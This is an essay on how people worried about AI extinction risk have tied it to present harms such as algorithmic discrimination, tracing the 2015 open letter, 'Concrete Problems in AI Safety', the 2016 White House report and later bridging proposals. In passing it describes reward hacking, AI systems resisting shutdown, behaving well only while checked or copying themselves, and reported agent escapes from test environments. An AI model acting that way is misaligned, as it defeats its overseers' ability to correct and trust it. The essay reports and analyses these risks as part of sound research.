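# Linking present AI harms to extinction risk as a way to win credibility

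## Two groups worried about AI, and the argument that joins them

The continuum argument is that the harm artificial intelligence (AI) already does and the risk that AI ends humanity differ in degree, and share causes, remedies or opponents. People who fear extinction have relied on it since about 2015. Many of them believe it, and it is also useful to them because a listener who dismisses extinction will usually accept that a biased algorithm is a problem.

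Present harms include discrimination, wrongful denial of services, loss of privacy, and fraud. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, and extinction risk is the chance that it ends humanity. Existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### The two communities

The AI ethics community mainly studies how AI systems affect people now. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, gave the example of a system that learns from biased data and then gives women lower credit card limits than men with identical qualifications. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), long-standing concern about biased computer systems revived among data-mining researchers in the 2000s and then centred on a series of workshops. At the 2014 NeurIPS workshop *Fairness,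 Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers listed employment, healthcare, education and policing among their concerns. A full conference followed in February 2018 at New York University's law school, where ACM FAccT (2018) expected over 450 people, including lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

Much of the field's technical work is about defining "fair." Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, while group fairness requires acceptance rates or error rates to match across groups. But people in the field are also increasingly willing to say that some systems should not be built at all, and their usual example is police facial recognition.

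The AI safety community mainly studies how advanced AI could cause accidents, escape control or enable catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community to the early 2000s and to overlapping ideas: effective altruism (a movement about doing the most good with available resources), longtermism (the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people today), and the study of existential risk. It grew through web forums, career advice and prize competitions, largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that working outside academia freed the researchers from its drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

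So the two groups had different founders, reading lists and places to publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the vocabulary of 3,555 papers. Racial disparity, injustice and lack of recourse appeared almost only in ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data appeared only in safety papers. Both sides wrote about opaque models, badly specified requirements, poor benchmarks and weak governance, but ethics papers treated governance mainly as a way to hold someone liable, while safety papers treated it mainly as a way to make systems technically reliable.

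People often call these "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, but the labels fit badly. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that they combine four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. An algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term in one respect and long-term in another. The confusion has also misdirected real arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's case for existential risk never depended on its coming soon.

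The labels have since become less accurate. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed that people stop using "long-term" to describe an event that many leading experts thought could happen within the decade. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, so a small version of the standard "long-term" worry is now a present harm.

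"Ethics" and "safety" are not much better as names. They identify the two sets of people fairly well but are a poor guide to subject matter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, biased policing is not a safety matter for the people subjected to it. Most research under the safety label does not concern catastrophe either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 28 papers on catastrophic risk among 2,182 safety papers, about 1.3%. None of the 2,182 named Black communities, and work on the harms those communities suffer, such as those in hiring, mostly appeared as ethics.

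### The science-fiction stigma

Extinction risk was harder to raise than discrimination because it sounded like a film plot. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they gave was that the public, with encouragement from the press, associated the idea with science fiction, which put some academics off. They also pointed to climate science, where researchers may understate their estimates to avoid looking alarmist, and where reputational pressure can affect which problems scientists take up. Häggström describes AI ethics speakers who open their talks by declaring Terminator scenarios out of scope, and in a 2023 debate the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction". A researcher who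 took extinction seriously therefore had a professional reason, on top of any intellectual one, to start from familiar harms. Critch and Krueger observed that most work relevant to extinction also bears on smaller problems, and that authors tend to explain it through those, which they called "a feature, not a bug". Krueger was blunter in the later *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, where he described the adoption of the phrase "AI safety", around 2015, as an effort to legitimise worry about extinction by broadening it to include things like self-driving cars that don't crash.

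### Three versions of the argument

Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine in 2023, makes the clearest short case for a continuum between present harms and extinction risk. They had helped collect signatures for that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk and were answering the complaint that it distracted from present harms.

Brauner and Chan's main claim is that present harms and extinction risk share a cause, which is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. For example, a health system's algorithm was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. Because institutions had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan also blame commercial competition and weak accountability, which push organisations to deploy systems before checking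 them. They argue that if organisations under the same pressure gave a much more powerful system the wrong target, the outcome could be human marginalisation or extinction.

The **shared remedy** version of the argument is that the same institutions would help with both present harms and extinction risk. Independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think they could also catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself. They also want human oversight of critical decisions and public monitoring of large-scale computing. A public register of incident reports would help both a discrimination lawyer and someone looking for early signs of lost control.

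Another argument is that the two groups share an opponent. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces both kinds of harm to the power of AI companies. Google sacked prominent members of its ethics team, Microsoft sacked an entire ethics team, and half of OpenAI's safety team left to found a rival because they thought the company was lax. Häggström also sees the two communities as natural allies, but against the accelerationists, who want AI companies to be free to race ahead.

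### A hiring model, then an agent

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications by whether the applicant would do the job well (*Q*). Nobody can observe *Q* for people who have never worked there, but the developers have years of records showing whom past managers hired (*H*). So they train a model to estimate P(*H* | *x*), the probability that a past manager would have hired someone with application *x*, although the employer wanted P(*Q* | *x*).

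If those managers used to pass over capable women, P(*H* | *x*) will be too low for capable women. More records of the same kind won't help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls this "target misalignment" and also finds it in the courts, where designers who want to predict crime have to predict re-arrest instead. The error can also reinforce itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes predictive policing in which over-policed neighbourhoods keep appearing "high-risk", and a hiring model would do much the same once its own picks were added to the next year's training data.

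Suppose the employer now replaces the sorter with a far more capable agent that writes the adverts, messages candidates, negotiates pay and spends a budget. Its target is to fill vacancies fast and cheaply, and nobody thought to include honesty towards candidates. That omission may not matter much in a weak agent, but it might matter a great deal in a strong one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) identifies conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person who set it arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the things the proxy counts and the things it omits depend on the same limited resources, so optimising hard enough for the former uses up what the latter need.

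The argument for extinction risk needs further premises. One is that AI can become better than humans at the skills that matter for taking control. Häggström sets out another, that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system reason to avoid being switched off, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged. A reader can accept everything about the hiring model and still reject either premise.

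Still, the two cases have much in common. The sorter and the agent both optimise a stand-in for what somebody wanted. An auditor can send the sorter pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and can read the agent's message logs. A vendor that dislikes audits probably dislikes both kinds for the same reasons: cost, delay and liability.

### Where the analogy breaks

If the employer instead likes the old workforce and asks for more of the same, then P(*H* | *x*) was the right target all along, and the model discriminates while doing exactly what the employer asked. Better techniques for making AI do what its owner intends would, if anything, make this worse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the underlying difference: safety researchers often blame a mis-specified objective, while ethics researchers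 blame social and technical systems that carry old inequities forward, and ask whose interests the objective represents. Bristow and colleagues consider it a euphemism to call a biased hiring decision a "misalignment". The shared-cause version of the argument therefore covers some discrimination, such as the health-spending case, but not discrimination that somebody wanted or was content to keep.

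The argument also fails in the other direction. The recruiting agent could have a spotless fairness record, with equal selection and error rates for every group, but that record wouldn't show what it would do to a manager who tried to shut it down. Critch and Krueger warned that methods which work on present systems but fail on stronger ones can create a false sense of security. Their example was the off switch, which works for a simple machine but is no use if the system runs food distribution or acts to prevent the shutdown.

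The remedies have a similar limit. A sorter scores a test application the way it scores any other, but a capable agent might behave well only while someone is checking. Häggström thinks this possibility already makes the strongest models harder to evaluate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proposes revising the target at intervals, which works only if the agent lets people revise it. Incident reports help because people survive incidents and learn from them, which Critch and Krueger note is impossible after an extinction.

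The shared-opponent argument may be the weakest of the three versions. Companies do not resist both concerns equally, and some appear to welcome talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues write that such talk can make a technology firm's product sound powerful, attract staff and investors, and draw regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement. That year, partly because of facts like these, AI ethics scholars objected that extinction campaigners distract from present harms and borrow the standing of AI ethics.

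In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy. They concede that the field often acts otherwise. Their proposal is a decent argument about who should take part when governments discuss AI safety, but it cannot show that a fix for one harm works on another.

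### Being true and being persuasive

The hiring example suggests that the continuum between present harms and extinction risk is partly real. The connection is fairly strong for bad proxies and outside scrutiny, but weak for deliberate injustice and for controlling a system that resists control. Brauner and Chan grant that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Whether invoking the continuum wins support is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. People may stop reading a sound argument at the word "extinction", and many may sign a petition that rests on a sloppy analogy.

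Häggström still considers the longtermist argument for AI safety valid, but he has lost enthusiasm for using it in public debate because it is a roundabout way to tell people that they and their families may be in danger within years.

Technical work can test whether the continuum is real. The evidence on whether it wins support comes from what happened when people tried it in research agendas, open letters, summits, bills and election campaigns. Each attempt raises four questions. Who joined, and were they already worried about extinction? Who objected, and on whose behalf? Did anyone adopt a law, a budget or a research programme, or only sign a statement? And what lasted after the news coverage faded or the government changed?

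## 2015 and 2016: extinction concern restated as accident research

By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both publicly warned that superhuman AI could end the human race, and some AI researchers thought the press coverage was harming their field's reputation. Both men advised the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. In the first days of 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet the people who were worried about extinction. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, described a private conference that the institute ran with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

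### A letter both camps could sign

The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The four-paragraph letter mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The closest it comes is the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in neural networks, and Oren Etzioni, who disliked the one-sided press coverage of AI's alleged risks. Max Tegmark, the physicist who ran the institute, had circulated the letter to find common ground between these camps. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, and the institute's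 count later passed 11,000.

A signature therefore shows very little about what the signer thought of extinction. Even someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy could sign. But the signatures were useful. Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

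The priorities paper that accompanied the letter, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), has the same title and a clever structure. The first part covers short-term research: jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and software that behaves as intended. For the last of these the authors distinguish four problems:

- verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification
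- validity: making sure that meeting the specification doesn't still lead to bad behaviour
- security: keeping outsiders from tampering with it
- control: letting people correct it once it is running

The part on long-term research uses the same four headings. Under validity, the first example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. A few pages later, the example is a very capable system that manipulates its own reward signal. The discussion of control starts with vehicles and weapons and ends with systems that resist being shut down. Russell and colleagues compare the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down, so their case doesn't require anyone to believe that such systems are likely.

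The list omits algorithmic discrimination, although a NeurIPS workshop on the subject had met only weeks before the letter came out. Race, class and gender come up in one sentence, about who might lose most from automation.

*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the first awards that July, which gave about $7 million to 37 research teams. The money came from Musk and from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000. Both were already concerned about advanced AI, so the grants are not evidence that the letter won over a new funder, but they did give academics a practical reason to work on the subject. Tegmark used the announcement to play down the Terminator scenario, saying its danger was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI" (Tech News Tech Gadgets, *These are the projects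 Elon Musk is funding to prevent killer AI*, 2017), the same verb critics used against his side a year later.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

One of the institute's grants supported Paul Christiano, who then co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that did most to recast concern about extinction as an engineering problem. He and his co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from a badly designed AI system, and sort accidents by where the design went wrong.

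"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes five research problems, grouped by what causes the accident. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the system may cause **negative side effects** because the objective omits things people care about, or it may engage in **reward hacking**, scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. The designer may instead know the right objective, but checking it often would take too many resources, which is the problem of **scalable oversight**. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is fine. **Safe exploration** means avoiding serious damage while trying things out, and **robustness to distributional shift** means coping with conditions unlike those in training. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to save time (a side effect) or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward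 hacking).

Amodei and colleagues say they set superintelligence aside because discussing accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They also expect work on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

In its discussion of side effects, for example, *Concrete Problems* turns the worry that a capable system would gather power into a question about what to subtract from a robot's score. The crudest answer is to penalise the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the world and its starting state, but then the robot will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything.

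Another idea is to penalise "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible future actions and the future state of its surroundings. This roughly measures how precisely the agent can control what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and would have more if it had the key. The measure can miss large effects, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two options and so counts for at most one bit. A robot with this penalty might also smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. A graduate student could work on all of these problems without having any view on extinction risk.

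"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is open about where its ideas came from. It cites Bostrom and thanks Toby Ord and Daniel Dewey, both researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. But it places fairness and privacy outside its subject, in a short list of "related problems" near the end, and expresses hope for "fruitful intersection". The list also includes deliberate misuse, which a 2018 report on malicious use of AI took up.

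### The White House adopts the argument

In October 2016, after five public workshops and 161 written comments, the US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Dario Amodei had spoken at the workshop on safety and control, and the report reproduces the five problems, including the cleaning robot example.

The council's technology committee expected human-level general AI to be decades away and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It made a version of the continuum argument, saying that government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. It held that the best way to prepare for speculative risks is to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while also funding some longer-term research.

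The committee went further than *Concrete Problems* by discussing fairness and safety in the same chapter and describing them as technically related. In both, developers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have done so. The report borrows an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once in the data. It then rejects real people from a small ethnic group, whose names are rare in the data only because the group is small. This unintended result would count as an accident under Amodei and colleagues' definition.

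The argument won support from people who agreed about little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, existed largely because of the fears that the committee had just set aside, yet its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising". The public comments that MIRI selected show how far the new vocabulary had spread. X, formerly Google X, endorsed the five problems as "the right technical challenges". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society of AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and in the same submission asked for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. Bostrom himself recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, including scalable oversight and reward hacking.

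The strategy won credibility for a research programme, but it is much less clear that it won any for extinction risk. If the right policies are the same whether or not the fear of extinction is justified, officials don't have to decide whether it is, but they also have no reason to do anything that only that fear would require. Hibbard (2016), who had signed the 2015 letter and shared the worry, complained about this in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. Hibbard suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

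Journalists covered the report selectively. Digital Trends presented it as a warning about discrimination in *White House report warns of bias concerns in application of AI*, while Mlot (2016) told readers not to worry about killer robots. The report's recommendations, issued three months before the administration left office, were mild. Agencies should check that systems making consequential decisions about individuals are effective and fair, and professional societies should keep building the field of safety engineering.

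### The objections of 2016

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who studied the social effects of AI, had already attacked the attention superintelligence was getting. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 essay in the New York Times, Crawford complained that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences, and called the hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems" of discrimination at work, at home and in the courts. In the essay's last lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might well be an artificial apex predator, but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

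Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made the case at more length in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), published in *Nature* in the week of the White House report. They argued that hospitals and courts were already using AI although nobody had an agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. They thought companies' three ways of responding to such concerns were valuable but insufficient: complying with rules and fixing embarrassments, designing with users' values in mind, and conducting thought experiments. They counted superintelligence as a thought experiment, like the trolley problem. They listed a proposed "red button" for stopping an AI system, which came out of safety research, under compliance, along with Google's correction of an image model that had labelled a Black couple as gorillas.

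Crawford and Calo wanted "social-systems analysis", which looks at everyone a system affects, from its conception through to its regulation. One of their examples was an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense. A model for predicting pneumonia complications advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although these patients were at high risk. The hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. The accident framing covered only part of another example, from Chicago. Police there used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a study found that it made those people more likely to become police targets without reducing crime. Better engineering might have improved the predictions, but it could not answer Crawford and Calo's further question of whether the police used similar methods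 to predict which officers would commit misconduct.

Crawford and Calo's article offers little evidence of distraction. It gives no figures for money or attention that safety research took from other work, and the 2015 grants were small and came from donors who might never have funded work on policing. Their point about neglect is stronger, because the priorities paper did leave out algorithmic discrimination.

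They were not complete outsiders either. Both had helped to organise the White House workshops, and Calo had commented on a draft of the priorities paper, which cites his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. Neither is on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, though, and neither helped to write *Concrete Problems*. The document with the most to offer on fairness came out of the process they had helped to run, which is probably no coincidence.

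### The problems against real deployments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the taxonomy's five problems with real failures. Both were at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects, and their short workshop paper draws on sources from 2020 and earlier.

The example for **safe exploration** is car companies that test on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. This resembles the known technical problem of making a system behave well while its supervisor is absent. But Uber's managers could review how operators behaved and rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". People also failed to use an existing safeguard properly in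 a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, when the driver could override Autopilot but relied on it too heavily to react.

Raji and Dobbe's example of **side effects** is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, putting them at risk for Netflix's benefit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong protection US law gives to video records. They also include harms that come from building a system at all, such as poor pay for the people who label disturbing images.

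Their example for **scalable oversight** is an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so Watson relied on guidelines and journal articles. Doctors never trusted it enough to use it on real patients. Regulators approved an important new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

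Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers neglect everyday engineering mistakes, theorise when they should study real cases, and judge failure by the designer's intentions even when other people's interests are at stake.

The accident framing can accommodate the complaint about everyday engineering. Amodei and colleagues' definition already includes implementation errors, and both the White House committee and AAAI wanted AI developers to learn from older safety-critical industries. A researcher can also treat Uber's operator and managers as parts of the system. The complaint about theory is fair, but Watson arguably supports the taxonomy, because its developers couldn't check the tool against what they cared about and the substitute they used failed.

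The complaint about intentions is much harder to answer, because an accident is by definition something the designer didn't want. Netflix put its subscribers at risk to improve its recommendations, and a company that underpays its labellers does so knowingly. Amodei and colleagues get close to the issue when they describe side effects as a stand-in for "negative externalities" and suggest that an agent should model everyone whose interests it might harm. But that is a demand on the agent, and Netflix itself chose to expose its subscribers' records.

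The Netflix case is an odd test of a concept that Amodei and colleagues meant for the actions of machines. Raji and Dobbe also picked their own examples and left out reward hacking and distributional shift, even though Tesla's failure to tell a white truck from the sky looks a lot like distributional shift. Their paper is better evidence of the limits of the accident framing than of how often it fails.

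People still use the taxonomy, including those who work on ethics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it to introduce safety, alongside a later and broader account that adds monitoring and systemic effects. Dobbe (2025) raised the objection again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

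## 2018 to 2026: proposals to join the two research fields, and what publication records show

Crawford's complaint that superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination drew replies from several researchers who thought the two sides should stop fighting. Their proposals range from a change of vocabulary to a political coalition, and several came from institutions that study existential risk. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers counted papers and co-authors to measure how separate the two fields had become.

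### Starting with what is easy to sell

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made one of the first proposals to reconcile the two fields. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that people did not have to choose between short-term and long-term threats when some actions would address both. The longer version, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), argues that the division that should matter is between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and researchers who care how it affects society, which would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side.

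To enlarge that side, Baum proposes that campaigners begin with discrimination, military uses and the safety of self-driving cars, because their importance is "relatively easy to sell". Baum expects AI researchers who get into the habit of thinking about social effects to keep it, and to apply it to more dangerous systems when those arrive. Some would also start reflecting on ethics and come to care about future generations, which is "precisely how many existing futurists came to be futurists". Similarly, rules for present AI make lawyers learn the technology and bring AI specialists into government, where they would be useful later.

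The claim about lasting habits is plausible, and Baum compares such habits to norms against slavery and racism. The claim about recruitment is weaker, because Crawford already cared a great deal about AI's effects on society and had concluded that existential risk was a distraction. People who come to worry about AI through its present harms to people may well agree with Crawford.

Baum rewrote Crawford's New York Times passage to suit the new alliance. In the new version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism" about AI, and the real problems are listed as inequality, unsafe medical products and cars, military dilemmas and, last, "some chance" of an existential threat. The passage makes the continuum argument, and anyone who cared about the first items would have little reason to object to it.

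But the two fields still differ in values. Baum explains that if all lives count equally, including those of the many people who may live in the future, then racial bias in sentencing can look trivial beside a risk to the whole species. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads people to ignore it. An ethics researcher might reasonably wonder how long the alliance would last.

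### How much the two sides need to agree on

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the divide "a mistake". It argued that people worried about the long term should care about present issues because today's policies, research directions and working relationships could shape what happens later. It also suggested that people who work on present issues could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This proposal offers more to people who already take the long term seriously than to someone investigating a hospital's algorithm this year.

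Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted the two sides to disagree more clearly. They thought two of their four dimensions, certainty and extremity, were better understood as reasons for choosing a subject. They charted research groups on the other two, how advanced the AI is and how far off its effects are. The AI Now Institute studied immediate effects of current systems, while Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI studied long-term effects of systems at every level. They placed most of their own work under the longer-term effects of AI not much more advanced than today's, a subject they thought people had neglected because of the usual two-way split.

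Prunkl and Whittlestone also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. How fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it are questions of fact. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as doubt that anyone can work productively on the problem now. Someone could share that doubt and still think extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people, and whether the worst off should come first, are questions of value that cannot be answered by forecasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities.

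In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) tried to make cooperation possible without settling the two communities' disagreements. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For instance, two people might both support compulsory independent audits of AI systems, one to find discrimination and the other to find early signs that a system is evading control. They can vote for the same bill without ever discussing extinction. Stix and Maas don't think the two communities need to merge fully.

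The arrangement suits a credibility strategy well, since nobody has to change their views. But it also limits what the strategy can achieve, because people's reasons matter again when someone has to decide what the auditors will look for, how much to spend on each kind of test, and what result should stop a product from going on sale.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that traced both kinds of harm to the power of AI companies proposed a much broader alliance, in which the two communities would campaign together to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, using competition law, liability, copyright suits and limits on computing power. In the comments, one reader objected that if superintelligence is not a danger, AI's expected harms are much smaller and its benefits might outweigh them. The post's author replied that even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected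 it to nuclear weapons, and that ethics people were in practice less keen on AI development than safety people were. The author may be right about who would join, but the objection still matters, because a person who thinks AI is mostly harmful in particular uses has a reason to regulate those uses but needs a further reason to stop the research altogether.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

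All of these proposals treat present harms and existential catastrophe as separate problems that might call for some of the same work. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects them more directly by arguing that present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe.

Most writing on the subject concerns what Kasirzadeh calls **decisive** risk, in which a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Under the **accumulative** hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens the systems a society depends on, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The contributing harms include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, personal data leaks, discrimination,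 surveillance and job losses.

Suppose AI-generated propaganda has left people unwilling to believe official announcements, and automation has put many of them out of work. Then a cyberattack shuts down the electricity supply. A country without these problems would restore power and recover, but here people ignore instructions, payments fail, and each failure makes the next more likely. No superintelligence is involved, and none of the actions that led to this looked like an existential threat.

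Kasirzadeh thinks this view can reconcile the two sides. It does answer part of the distraction charge, because someone who works on disinformation would also be working on existential risk. It also changes who counts as an expert, because people who study elections or financial systems would know more about this kind of risk than people who study hypothetical agents. According to Kasirzadeh, the two discussions grew apart partly because writers on existential risk focused on such agents, and partly because many of them held worldviews, such as longtermism, that ethics researchers found objectionable or irrelevant.

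The hypothesis holds only if the harms reinforce one another faster than people adapt to them and the resulting collapse is permanent. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which harms become critical, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. A permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction.

Some present harms fit the accumulative hypothesis less well than others. Societies have treated minorities unjustly for centuries without collapsing, so a biased credit limit is unlikely to lead to collapse. If discrimination matters only because it might contribute to a collapse, most of it matters little. Few people in AI ethics would accept that conclusion, and the hypothesis doesn't require it, but a campaigner who uses the hypothesis to win them over might easily imply it.

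### Safety research that has nothing to do with extinction

People who worry about extinction have often relied on more familiar problems for credibility. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that tying AI safety to existential risk may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may give the public the idea that the field studies nothing else. People who don't believe in the risk might also resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

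To show what else the field contains, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 results and sorted those into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when their data is mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The next largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring systems. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", was the closest to the fear of losing control of AI. It includes work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it and on what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code.

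That result depends heavily on where they looked. The search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, so it missed posts about extinction on those forums. It would include a paper on making an image classifier "robust" to bad labels if the paper mentioned a need for safe AI. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent work on large language models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits.

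The review is good evidence that a great deal of safety research requires no belief in extinction risk, much as the White House committee had assumed in 2016, but it is not evidence that the engineers and the people worried about extinction belong to one community or would see each other as colleagues.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between safety and ethics from the names on papers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. A language model then removed papers that were really about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper got a score:

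*s* = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

Papers that scored 1 counted as "pure" safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Each author also got a score, calculated the same way from all of their papers.

They then drew a network in which a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two people in the same field:

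*H* = links within a field ÷ all links

Roytburg and Miller found that *H*, the share of co-author links that join people in the same field, was 83.1% among authors with at least two papers. It would be about half if two groups of similar size chose their co-authors without regard to field. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels 1,000 times, *H* was almost never as high as with the real labels. *H* rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors.

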